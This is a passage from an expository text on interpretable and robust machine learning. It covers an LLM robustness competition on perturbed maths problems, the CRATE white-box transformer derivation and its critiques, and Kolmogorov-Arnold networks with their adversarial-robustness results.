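Three-week-old CDC reports estimated current flu levels better than Google did. A model combining the two had less than half of Google's error, so the searches did contain useful information. But they had to be recalibrated against fresh reports, which supports the modest claim in *Epistemic Compression* that simple models are easy to correct.

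However, the plain model did well partly because it received a new CDC report every week. A black box with the same reports might have done as well or better. The plain model would also react slowly to a sudden pandemic, because its main evidence is always out of date.

### Predicting whether a correct answer will survive

People learned that the flu and sepsis models were unreliable by waiting for outcomes. It would be better to detect unreliability in advance by looking inside a model. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition to test whether anyone can do this for language models that solve hard mathematics problems. The models come from entries to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a separate contest.

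Each test case consists of a problem X, a model M that solves it, and a type of change Δ. Entrants have to predict whether the model will still be right after the change. The label is

- 0 (not robust) if the model gets most of the changed versions wrong;
- 1 (robust) otherwise.

Mathematicians produce the changed versions by turning a problem into a template. For example, one problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. In the template, the side lengths are blanks, and a short program works out the correct answer for any permitted values. The organisers can then generate as many versions as they like and mark the answers automatically. They can also reword the problem, rename its variables, move it to a different setting, or add typing errors or irrelevant facts. A harsher change is to remove a necessary premise, which tests whether the model detects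 that the problem no longer has a solution.

The proposal gives examples of how far accuracy can fall:

| Model | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Edits by an expert that keep the answer the same | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Removing a premise | 100% | 10% |

The organisers chose these individual problems as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each may come from as few as ten attempts. In that case, a fall from six correct answers to three could easily be chance. As with the hospitals, a large drop doesn't necessarily mean a low final score, since GPT-5.2 lost 40 percentage points and still answered correctly more than half the time.

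There are 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems. With at least eight models, that gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Half of the problems in each set are new, so a model can't have memorised their solutions from the internet. A separate track for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters allows methods that would need too much compute to run on larger ones.

Štefánik and colleagues have published results for two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. The first trains a classifier on the model's internal numbers at the last word of the problem. It was right 58% of the time, give or take 7.5 points, compared with 50% for guessing, so it may have learned very little. The second uses signs of how confident the model is while it reasons, and was right 69% of the time, give or take 10 points.

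The competition's labels measure something narrower than understanding, although its website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describes the task as telling which AI truly understands a problem and which is faking it. Under the majority rule, a model that fails on 40% of the changed versions counts as robust, while one that understands the geometry but fails because of typing errors does not. The organisers reduce the problem by leaving out borderline cases.

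The rules also let entrants use any signal, including statistics available without examining a model's internals. A team could win without explaining how any of the models produce their outputs, and the confidence method's early lead makes this a real possibility. The organisers plan to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026.

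## A transformer derived from an equation

The language models in that competition are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens, represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The first half of each layer, called attention, mixes information between tokens, and the second half changes each token separately. Engineers arrived at this design by experiment. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) derives a closely related design from an equation. The resulting network is CRATE (short for coding rate transformer), the more practical relative of ReduNet mentioned earlier.

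### Tokens and the coding rate

In an image, the tokens are small patches. The network turns each patch into d numbers and arranges the N tokens as the columns of a d × N table Z. One can picture each token as an arrow in d-dimensional space.

The coding rate estimates how much information it takes to record all the tokens to a precision ε:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ)

ZᵀZ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens, a measure of their similarity, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant (det) measures a volume, so the rate is high when the tokens point in many different directions and low when they nearly coincide.

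ReduNet compares this total with the cost of describing each class separately, so someone has to label every example. But a photograph may show a dog on a sofa, and nobody labels the patches. CRATE instead assumes that each token lies close to one of K subspaces, which are lines, planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts. A matrix Uₖ with p columns describes subspace k, and UₖᵀZ is the projection of the tokens onto it. The cost of describing the tokens one subspace at a time is

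Rᶜ(Z) = Σ R(UₖᵀZ), summing over the K subspaces

with p in place of d inside R. Yu and colleagues argue that a good set of tokens makes the following quantity, the sparse rate reduction, as large as possible:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

Here ‖Z‖₀ counts the numbers in Z that aren't zero, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

An invented example with two tokens of two numbers each shows what the terms do. The two subspaces are the horizontal and vertical axes, ε is 1, λ is 0.1 and the logarithms are natural.

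| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | Nonzero numbers | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (0.71, 0.71) | 0.549 | 0.405 | 4 | −0.256 |
| Both (1, 0) | 0.549 | 0.347 | 2 | 0.003 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 0.693 | 0.405 | 4 | −0.112 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0.405 | 2 | 0.088 |

Moving both tokens from the diagonal onto an axis lowers Rᶜ. Turning one of them onto the other axis raises R by more than it raises Rᶜ, so the objective favours tokens that aren't all identical. The last two arrangements differ only in how many numbers are nonzero, so without the sparsity penalty they would score the same.

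### The compression step

Like ReduNet, CRATE uses algorithm unrolling, so each layer performs one step of an optimisation method. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, trace unrolling to a 2010 network by Gregor and LeCun.

Yu and colleagues divide each layer into two half-steps. The first one lowers Rᶜ by gradient descent, which means taking a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. Write Sₖ for the table of similarities between tokens after projection onto subspace k, and γ for p/(Nε²). The gradient is then

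∇Rᶜ = γ Σ UₖUₖᵀZ (I + γSₖ)⁻¹

Computing this exactly means inverting a large matrix for every subspace in every layer, which is slow, so they simplify it.

- They replace the inverse (I + γSₖ)⁻¹ with I − γSₖ. This is the matrix version of 1/(1 + a) ≈ 1 − a, which works well when a is small (0.909 against 0.9 for a = 0.1) and badly when it isn't (0.5 against 0 for a = 1).
- They replace the similarities in Sₖ with softmax(Sₖ), which turns each column into positive weights that add up to 1. The idea is that only tokens from the same subspace should influence one another. If a token has a similarity of 1 with itself and −1 with another token, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.
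- They assume that the subspaces together fill the whole space, so that the matrices UₖUₖᵀ add up to I.

With a step of size κ, the half-step becomes

new Z = (1 − κγ)Z + κγ² A(Z), where A(Z) = Σ UₖUₖᵀZ softmax(Sₖ)

A(Z) has the form of attention. It projects the tokens onto each subspace, replaces each one with a weighted average of tokens similar to it, and adds up the results across subspaces. In an ordinary transformer, each parallel unit of attention, called a head, has three learned matrices: the query, key and value. Here each head corresponds to a subspace and uses one matrix, Uₖ, for all three. The part of the formula that carries Z forward matches a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

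### The sparsifying step

The second half-step should raise R(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀. Its gradient also contains a matrix inverse, and this time Yu and colleagues change the problem. They introduce a square matrix D, called a dictionary, whose columns are nearly at right angles, and look for sparse tokens from which D can rebuild the current ones. Because D hardly does more than rotate the tokens, R stays about the same while the number of nonzero entries falls. One step of a standard method for this problem, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm or ISTA, gives

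next Z = max(0, Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

where Z is now the output of the first half-step and η is another step size. If D is simply the identity, the middle term disappears. With ηλ = 0.1, a token (0.8, 0.05, −0.3) then becomes (0.7, 0, 0), since the step subtracts 0.1 from every number and sets anything negative to zero.

The ISTA step replaces the small two-layer network in an ordinary transformer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it because it is simple and works well, and that the choice lacks a rigorous justification. They also give a second derivation, which produces a slightly simpler version of the step. It assumes that all tokens have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, which they expect to be true only before training.

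### What the white-box claim covers

Yu and colleagues say the objective, the network and the representation it learns are all "fully mathematically interpretable". They give every matrix in the derived network a stated role. Each Uₖ describes a subspace and each D a dictionary.

However, the usual training doesn't use the sparse rate reduction, and adjusts the matrices only to reduce classification errors. In the group's account, training determines the subspaces, and each layer improves the objective for the subspaces it is given. Each layer has its own subspaces and dictionary, so a twelve-layer CRATE takes one step on each of twelve different objectives, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes many steps on one. A step that improves the objective for one layer's subspaces can worsen it for the next layer's.

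The network that Yu and colleagues trained also departs from the derivation. According to Hu and colleagues, it replaces the matrices Uₖ at the output of the attention step with a separate learned matrix W, which has no role in the equation. Hu and colleagues trained both versions, along with two of their own, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes:

| Network | Attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
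|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | Uses the derived output matrices | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| CRATE-N | Same, but subtracts A(Z) instead of adding it | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| CRATE-T | Transposes the output matrix | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| CRATE | Uses the separate learned matrix W | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Restoring the derived matrices lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on CIFAR-100. The white-box claim fits CRATE-C best, but the published accuracy was measured on CRATE. Transposing the output matrix recovers most of the lost accuracy without adding parameters, though the theory doesn't explain why.

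As with ReduNet, a component can have a stated role without having a meaning that a person can use. We know from the derivation that head 3 projects tokens onto a subspace, but not whether that subspace has anything to do with dogs. The evidence about meaning comes from looking at trained networks. Buchanan and colleagues show pictures in which the last layer's attention picks out the main object and different heads respond to different kinds of object, although the network learned only to classify whole images.

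In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well the networks' features follow objects. They automatically extracted object outlines from the features and compared them with the reference outlines in COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs. On a scale of 0 to 100, an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) scored 0.4, CRATE 1.0, and an enlarged CRATE 1.4. CRATE's features therefore follow objects better than the ViT's, but all three scores are very low.

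### Accuracy on photographs

Buchanan and colleagues compare CRATE with ViTs on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last two columns of this table give results after they trained the networks further on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of pet breeds.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
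| CRATE-Small | 13.1 million | 69.2% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% | 83.6% | 87.4% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% | 81.8% | 88.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% | 83.2% | 88.6% |

"White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction" describes CRATE and ViT as comparable at similar sizes. On ImageNet, CRATE-Base is close to ViT-Small, which is about the same size, trailing it by 1.6 points. But CRATE-Large, with three and a half times as many parameters as ViT-Small, is still 1.1 points behind it and slightly behind even ViT-Tiny. CRATE-Large is more than three times the size of CRATE-Base but scores only half a point higher.

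The ViTs in this table could be stronger. Another table in the same book lists a ViT-Small of the same size at 79.8%, so the training recipe matters more here than the choice between CRATE and ViT. CRATE also improves with a better recipe, and its best version before the changes described next reached 79.5%.

Yang and colleagues traced CRATE's poor scaling to the sparsifying step, whose single square dictionary has an eighth as many parameters as the matching part of an ordinary transformer. Their version, CRATE-α, makes three changes. In a test with images cut into large patches, accuracy started at 68.5%.

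- A dictionary with four times as many columns, and two ISTA steps instead of one, added 5.3 points.
- A second, separate dictionary for turning the sparse code back into tokens added 2.0 points.
- A skip connection around the whole step added 0.7 points.

After pre-training on a larger set of photographs, CRATE-α with smaller patches reached 83.2% at Base size and 85.1% at Large size, so the design does scale with these changes. At the largest size tested, where the network learned from captioned images, a standard ViT still did better.

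Yang and colleagues say that the changes preserve the mathematical interpretability. This is doubtful for the second change, because a sparse code that one dictionary produced no longer has to rebuild the token when a different dictionary decodes it. The changes also bring the step much closer to an ordinary transformer. The first ISTA step starts from a code of all zeros, so it reduces to

code = max(0, ηDᵀZ − ηλ)

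which is a standard hidden layer. If the calculation stopped there, decoding the result with the second dictionary and adding Z would give exactly the second half of an ordinary transformer layer. Only the second ISTA step makes CRATE-α different. Most of the lost accuracy came back as the design moved towards the one that engineers had found by experiment. Advocates can read this as a sign that the theory explains why the ordinary design works, and critics can read it as a sign that the theory follows practice.

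CRATE is also worse at predicting text than GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The usual score is a loss, and e raised to the loss gives the number of equally likely next words (or parts of words) that would match the uncertainty in the model's predictions.

| Model | Parameters | Loss | Equivalent number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 2.85 | 17 |
| CRATE | 60 million | 3.37 | 29 |
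| CRATE-α, small | 57 million | 3.28 | 27 |
| CRATE-α, base | 120 million | 3.14 | 23 |

The original CRATE had half as many parameters as GPT-2, which accounts for some of the difference. CRATE-α was about the same size as GPT-2, but Yang and colleagues ran out of time and resources and stopped training it at 55% of the planned steps. These models are all far smaller than current chatbots, so the results don't show how a large white-box language model would perform.

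### The missing term

The derived half-step was (1 − κγ)Z + κγ²A(Z), but the layer that Yu and colleagues built is Z + A(Z), up to a constant in front of A(Z). It omits the factor (1 − κγ), which shrinks Z. Hu and colleagues noticed that, without this factor, the attention step does the opposite of what its designers wanted.

The reason is easiest to see with one subspace and a single token that consists of one number, s. The rate is then

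Rᶜ = ½ ln(1 + γs²)

For small a, ln(1 + a) is close to a − a²/2. Reducing s lowers a, but lowering −a²/2 requires increasing s, because this second term only corrects the first for being too big. The shrinking factor comes from the first term and A(Z) from the second. A layer that leaves out the shrinking factor keeps only the step that lowers the second term, so it increases s.

With s = 1, γ = 1 and a step of 0.1, the exact gradient is s/(1 + s²) = 0.5, so the true step lowers s to 0.95. In the CRATE layer, the softmax of a single number is 1, so A(Z) is s and the step raises s to 1.1. The next table adds a second case, with two tokens at 1 and −1, and includes the derived formula with its shrinking factor still in place.

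| Step | One token | Rate | Two tokens | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.347 | 1 and −1 | 0.549 |
| Exact gradient | 0.95 | 0.322 | 0.967 and −0.967 | 0.527 |
| Derived formula | 1 | 0.347 | 0.976 and −0.976 | 0.533 |
| CRATE layer | 1.1 | 0.396 | 1.076 and −1.076 | 0.599 |

The derived formula lowers the rate for two tokens, though by less than the exact gradient does, and leaves it unchanged for one token. The CRATE layer raises the rate in both cases.

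Hu and colleagues found the same thing at a realistic size. They passed 196 random tokens of 384 numbers each through twelve layers that contained only the attention step, with six heads and random subspaces. In every layer, the step increased the rate, measured on the same subspaces before and after.

Hu and colleagues try to correct this in CRATE-N by subtracting A(Z), which takes the single token from 1 to 0.9. CRATE-N beats CRATE-C by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 on CIFAR-100, so following the objective more closely seems to help. But it scores well below CRATE-T, which keeps the wrong sign, and they list this among their study's limitations.

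The attention-only test refutes the unqualified claim that CRATE's attention step lowers Rᶜ, which is the role the derivation gives it. But the test may exaggerate the harm in a full network, because the error could be mostly one of scale. When γ is 1, Z + A(Z) is exactly twice ½Z + ½A(Z), which is the derived step with κ = ½. The layer therefore takes a correct step and then doubles every token, and the doubling raises the rate. The derivation assumes tokens of length 1, and practical versions of CRATE rescale the tokens before each half-step, which could cancel much of the doubling. The test ran the update without this rescaling.

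### What each side measured

Yu and colleagues tested whether CRATE's layers work as designed, with encouraging results. They fed ImageNet photographs through a trained CRATE-Small in batches of 1,000. At every layer, they measured Rᶜ just after the attention step and the share of nonzero entries just after the sparsifying step. Both usually fell from one layer to the next. The share of nonzero entries rose in the last layer, which they attributed to the classifier that follows it. An untrained network did much worse on both measures, and longer training improved them.

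This doesn't contradict the attention-only test. Between their successive readings of Rᶜ, the tokens go through an attention step and a sparsifying step. If attention raises Rᶜ by 10 and the sparsifying step then lowers it by 15, the readings will fall steadily even though attention is working against the objective. Isolating attention's effect requires measuring Rᶜ just before and just after the attention step on the same subspaces, as Hu and colleagues did in their simplified network.

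They also followed the whole objective through complete networks on the CIFAR photographs. They flipped its sign, so that lower is better:

λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ(Z) − R(Z)

Before training, this sum fell almost continuously through the first nine of the twelve layers and rose in the last three, both in CRATE and in their three variants. So the first nine layers together improve the objective, even when the attention step has the wrong sign. Hu and colleagues suspect that setting negative numbers to zero in the sparsifying step also compresses the tokens, but they left this for later work.

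When the sum falls, it is hard to tell which term is responsible. The attention-only test uses 196 tokens of 384 numbers each, or 75,264 entries in total. At the paper's setting of λ = 0.1, reducing the share of nonzero entries by one percentage point lowers the sum by about 75, so sparser tokens could produce much of the fall without any compression.

Training then raised the sum at nearly every layer of all four networks. Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses so hard that it discards useful information, and that training undoes some of this. Their result is not directly comparable with the apparently opposite one from Yu and colleagues, who measured Rᶜ and sparsity separately, left out R(Z), and used a larger network and other photographs. Yu and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the values fall from one layer to the next. The sum can fall across a trained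 network's layers even if it is higher at every layer than before training. It would take both sets of measurements on the same network to settle how much of the disagreement remains.

### Whether a better score means a better network

If training moves the objective in the wrong direction, the objective might have little to do with how well a network performs. Hu and colleagues tested this with 64 networks that differed in type, width, batch size, learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They trained each until its loss on the CIFAR-10 training images fell to 0.01, then measured the generalisation gap, which is how much higher the loss was on images held back from training.

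They tested how well the sign-flipped objective, averaged over layers, predicts the gap, and did the same for 22 other measures proposed for this purpose. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if, in every pair of networks, the one with the lower score has the smaller gap, −1 if it always has the larger gap, and 0 if there is no pattern.

| Measure | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Sparse rate reduction (sign flipped) | 0.445 |
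| Inverse of the classification margin | 0.415 |
| Flatness of the training loss | 0.333 |
| Number of parameters | −0.351 |

The objective ranked first with a τ of 0.445, which means it put about 72% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 71% for the runner-up. These figures cover only the 32 networks of one width, which Hu and colleagues chose to present because the correlations were clearer there. The lead over the runner-up is therefore weak evidence, though the positive correlation itself gives the theory some support.

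Hu and colleagues describe the correlation as a sign of a causal relationship, but a correlation alone can't establish one. A better test is to change the objective, which they did by adding it to the training loss, in practice only for the last layer. Accuracy rose in every case, with the largest gain, 1.1 points, for CRATE-C on CIFAR-100. The standard CRATE gained 0.12 points on each dataset, or twelve images out of the 10,000 in each test set, which could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues say their conclusions apply only to the CRATE family, because the objective isn't properly defined for a transformer with separate query, key and value matrices.

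### Later derivations

In their 2026 textbook, Buchanan and colleagues derive CRATE again. Their derivation includes the shrinking factor, but they present the layer without it and don't comment on the difference. They again report that compression and sparsity improve in almost every layer of a trained network.

One of the book's newer results nevertheless works as a partial defence. It concerns a network made only of attention steps of the form Z + ηA(Z), with no shrinking factor. The tokens start out close to known subspaces that lie at right angles to one another, with some random noise that pushes each token towards the wrong subspaces. The theorem says that every layer multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by the same number:

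new ratio = (1 + ητ) × old ratio

Here τ is a threshold between ½ and 1 (unrelated to Kendall's τ). With η = 0.5 and τ = 0.8, each layer multiplies the ratio by 1.4, so twelve layers improve it about 57-fold. The step enlarges the part of a token that lies in the right subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. The tokens get longer, which raises Rᶜ, but they also get cleaner, which the ratio captures because it doesn't depend on length. On this view, Rᶜ should not have been measured without rescaling the tokens.

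However, the theorem covers only a narrow case. It applies to a modified softmax that sets any weight below a threshold to zero, where the threshold is above ½. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so at most one can exceed the threshold, and for these tokens it is the token's weight on itself. Each token therefore attends only to itself, although attention is meant to combine information from different tokens. In simulations with the unmodified softmax, the ratio also improved from layer to layer.

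A trained network of this type, with 22 million parameters, reached 71.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for a ViT of the same size. It slightly outperformed CRATE-Base, which has about as many parameters but also has a sparsifying step. Differences in training may explain this, but the result raises the question of how much the second half of the derivation contributes.

Another design in the book, the Token Statistics Transformer (ToST), avoids this omission. Its derivation starts from an upper bound on the compression cost whose gradient needs no matrix inverse, so there is no series to cut short. The resulting step subtracts each token's components along the directions in which its group of tokens varies little. In the one-number case above, the step takes s from 1 to 0.95, as the exact gradient does. The derivation still treats each token's group as fixed during the step,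 and the practical version drops the requirement that the columns of each Uₖ be at right angles.

ToST never compares tokens in pairs, so doubling the number of tokens doubles the computation in its attention step, rather than quadrupling it as in ordinary attention. With 22.6 million parameters, it reached 77.9% on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% for a ViT of similar size. On a benchmark of long inputs, it averaged 59.9%, while an ordinary transformer averaged 59.2%. ToST is better evidence for the deductive approach than CRATE is, because the mathematics led to a different operation that needs less computation, and the layer follows the formula more closely.

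### Attacks and changed data

None of these experiments tests a CRATE network on adversarial examples or compares its accuracy before and after a shift in the data. The tests on CIFAR-100 and pets come closest to measuring the effect of a shift, but the networks were trained further on the new photographs. The work described here therefore does not test the reliability claim for this family of networks.

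The derivation gives no particular reason to expect robustness. The sparse rate reduction scores the tokens of one image at a time, and no term in it limits how much the output can change when the image changes slightly. The signal-to-noise theorem implies protection against small random noise only when the noise points away from a token's own subspace. An attacker could instead change the token within that subspace, where each layer would amplify the change along with the signal.

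## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks: readable curves and conflicting robustness results

The derivation of CRATE gives each matrix a role, but the trained matrices are still just tables of numbers to a reader. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection has a curve that anyone can plot, like the curves of an additive model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the current design in *KAN* and claim that it is more accurate and easier to interpret than an ordinary network on small scientific problems.

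### A curve on every connection

The name comes from a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It covers any continuous function of n inputs that each lie between 0 and 1, and guarantees that one can write the function as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φₖ(φₖ₁(x₁) + … + φₖₙ(xₙ)), summing over k from 1 to 2n + 1

Every φ and Φ is a continuous function of one variable, so addition is the only step that combines the inputs. For two inputs, the formula uses ten inner functions (φ) and five outer functions (Φ).

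A KAN turns this pattern into a layer that engineers can stack. If the values xᵢ enter a layer, the j-th value that leaves it is

new xⱼ = Σ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ), summing over i

Each connection has its own learned curve φⱼᵢ, and each node only adds. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies by a number and every node applies the same fixed curve. (A later version, KAN 2.0, also has nodes that multiply, according to *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025).)

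A KAN with one layer and one output is an additive model, and a second layer lets it represent interactions between inputs. For example, a KAN needs only three curves to do what the small network described earlier does, which is to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two of the curves are straight lines that pass x₁ and x₂ on unchanged. The third, outer curve takes their sum and returns 0 for a sum of 0, 1 for a sum of 1, and 0 for a sum of 2. With a third input and an outer curve that rises back to 1 at a sum of 3, the KAN can also detect whether an odd number of inputs are on, which no sum of curves and pairwise surfaces can do.

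Each curve has two parts:

φ(x) = u × b(x) + v × spline(x)

The base component b(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is a fixed curve that stays near zero for very negative x and approaches x for large positive x. The spline is made of short cubic pieces that join smoothly at grid points. Training sets the weights u and v and the shape of the spline. A finer grid allows the spline to have more detail.

### From a trained network to a formula

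Liu and colleagues demonstrate the method on data generated from exp(sin(πx) + y²), with an imaginary user who wants to discover the formula.

1. The user trains a KAN with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which has 15 curves. The training loss includes a penalty on the average size of the curves and another that favours concentrating this size in a few of them.
2. The software deletes any hidden node whose incoming curves, or whose outgoing curves, all have an average size below 0.01. This removes four of the five nodes and leaves three curves.
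3. The user recognises the curves as a sine, a square and an exponential, or asks the software for suggestions. The curves may be shifted or stretched, so the software fits each one as c × f(ax + b) + d, where f is the named function.
4. The user trains the network again, adjusting only a, b, c and d. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, a sign that the formula is right.
5. The software prints the result, 1.0 × e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

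The second round of training matters because replacing a learned curve with a named function changes the network. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Finite Element Model Updating* (2026), which uses KANs to find formulas for the energy stored in stretched materials, refits all the coefficients for this reason. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) instead includes candidate functions during training, which leaves less to convert into named functions afterwards.

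Converting a network to a formula goes further than most forms of inspection, because it gives the user something short enough to check by hand. But the demonstration was favourable, because the data came from a formula that is made of familiar functions and that a small KAN can represent exactly.

Even a correct formula may be hard to understand. In relativity, two speeds u and v, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to give (u + v)/(1 + uv). When Liu and colleagues built a KAN for this by hand, they needed five layers. Training found one with two layers, which corresponds to

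tanh(artanh(u) + artanh(v))

If both speeds are 0.5, each inner curve gives 0.55, the sum is 1.10, and the outer curve correctly turns that into 0.8. Physicists call the inner quantity rapidity, but someone unfamiliar with it would see three unexplained curves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a calculation into fewer nodes can make it harder to interpret.

### Why the curves stop being readable

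A curve in an additive model shows how an input affects the score, but a first-layer curve in a deeper KAN shows only the first step of the calculation. In the example with two switches, the line for x₁ rises steadily, yet switching on x₁ lowers the output when x₂ is already on. Seeing this requires following x₁ through the sum and the outer curve. With more layers, most curves take a hidden sum as input, and that sum may not correspond to any named quantity.

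Wider networks are also harder to read because they have more curves. In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* by Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), the smallest network for reading handwritten digits has 784 inputs, 64 hidden nodes and 10 outputs. That makes 784 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 50,816 curves, compared with 56 graphs in the pneumonia model. Looking at each curve for ten seconds would take 141 hours. The paper's largest fully connected KAN has about 3.6 million curves.

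The theorem doesn't solve these problems. Its curves can be jagged or even fractal, and a spline can't learn such a curve in practice, which is why many researchers dismissed the theorem as useless for machine learning. Liu and colleagues hope to avoid jagged curves by adding layers, since most functions in science are smooth and built from simpler ones. Their example is

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

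which has smooth curves in a three-layer KAN but may have none in a two-layer one. They know of no version of the theorem for deeper networks. They do prove that a finer grid rapidly reduces the smallest achievable error, but they start by assuming that smooth curves exist. Neither result guarantees that training will find those curves, or that the curves will mean anything to a person.

The learned part of the curves may also matter less than it appears to. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KAN) for Time Series Classification and Robust Analysis*, Dong, Zheng and Chen (2024) trained three-layer KANs on 128 datasets of measurements over time, then tried leaving out either part of the curves. The table gives the median accuracy across the datasets.

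| Grid intervals | Both parts | Spline only | Base only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 69.8% | 43.2% | 77.0% |

The base has no grid, so its figure is the same in every row. With five intervals, leaving out the splines lowered the median by only half a point. On one dataset they examined more closely, the splines also contributed much smaller values to the final scores than the base did. They conclude that the base component mostly determines the output.

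A KAN without splines is practically an ordinary network, because all its curves are multiples of the same fixed shape. A reader who studied the bends of each spline in Dong's networks could therefore be studying the part that matters least. Dong's networks were trained without Liu's penalty on the size of the curves, so the splines' importance could differ in a network trained for readability.

Summaries of the curves can mislead too. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers*, Sestak (2026) trained a KAN to distinguish stars, galaxies and quasars from their brightness in five colour bands and their redshift (how far their light has shifted to longer wavelengths). Ranking the inputs by the size of their first-layer curves put the ultraviolet band first and redshift fourth, whereas SHAP, applied to an ordinary network, put redshift first and ultraviolet fifth.

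Sestak attributes the disagreement to the two methods measuring different things. But when Sestak retrained the KAN without redshift, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 77.3%, a large drop for an input ranked fourth of six in importance. The size of a first-layer curve is a poor guide to an input's importance because later layers can magnify or shrink the curve's effect.

### Gentle curves and steep functions

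Alter and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect KANs to resist attacks. It depends on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. The constant of f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for every x and x′

where ‖x − x′‖ is the length of the change. If a yes-or-no classifier gives a score z and switches at zero, no change shorter than |z|/L can reverse its answer. A score of 4 is therefore safe up to a length of 0.5 if L is 8, and up to a length of 2 if L is 2.

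Even if a KAN spreads a complicated function over many gentle curves, as hoped, their small slopes can still add up to a large change, because each node sums its curves. Many small weights had the same effect in the linear classifier of digits.

Stacking layers can make the function even steeper, because their constants may multiply. Three layers that each have a constant of 2 can have a combined constant of 8. *Generalization Bounds and Model Complexity for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) derives a measure of complexity that depends partly on this product.

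Lowering the constant also doesn't help if the scores fall by the same factor. For example, halving a classifier's output halves both L and z, so the safe distance stays the same.

One type of KAN is easier to verify because of its structure. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026), which found few attempts to verify KANs, describes a design whose curves guarantee that the output is monotonic. A verifier can therefore find the range of outputs over a whole box of inputs by running the network on only two corners of the box. However, such a network can't represent relations like the one with two switches, where an input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it.

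### Comparisons with ordinary networks

Most tests of KANs use projected gradient descent, or PGD, an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

next x = clip(x + α × sign(∇ₓJ))

Here α is the step size and J is the training loss. The clip operation moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. PGD recalculates the gradient at each step, so it can account for nonlinearity in the network that a single large step would miss.

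Dong and colleagues found that PGD fooled KANs less often than ordinary networks on their time-series data. At the largest attack size, it almost always fooled the ordinary networks on nearly half of the datasets. The most robust model was an ordinary network with a KAN as its last layer. The attack's success rate against this model stayed below about 75% on half of the datasets. A KAN with an ordinary last layer lost the advantage. The researchers attribute the robustness to the lower Lipschitz constants they measured in the models that did well.

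Another of their results contradicts this explanation. KANs with 50 grid intervals had higher constants than KANs with one interval, yet PGD did no better against them on 104 of the 128 datasets. Dong and colleagues suspect that the splines had steep gradients but little influence on the answer, and that those gradients misdirected the attack. If so, the networks weren't robust, and a better attack would have found the errors.

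Alter and colleagues' results on handwritten digits give some support to this suspicion. The table shows the accuracy of their largest networks when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about an eighth of its range. AutoAttack is a standard package of attacks.

| Network | No attack | One step | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN, fully connected | 94.5% | 37.8% | 1.6% | 0% |
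| Ordinary, fully connected | 97.5% | 9.6% | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| KAN, convolutional | 99.5% | 84.7% | 31.3% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary, convolutional | 99.5% | 55.9% | 0.01% | 0% |

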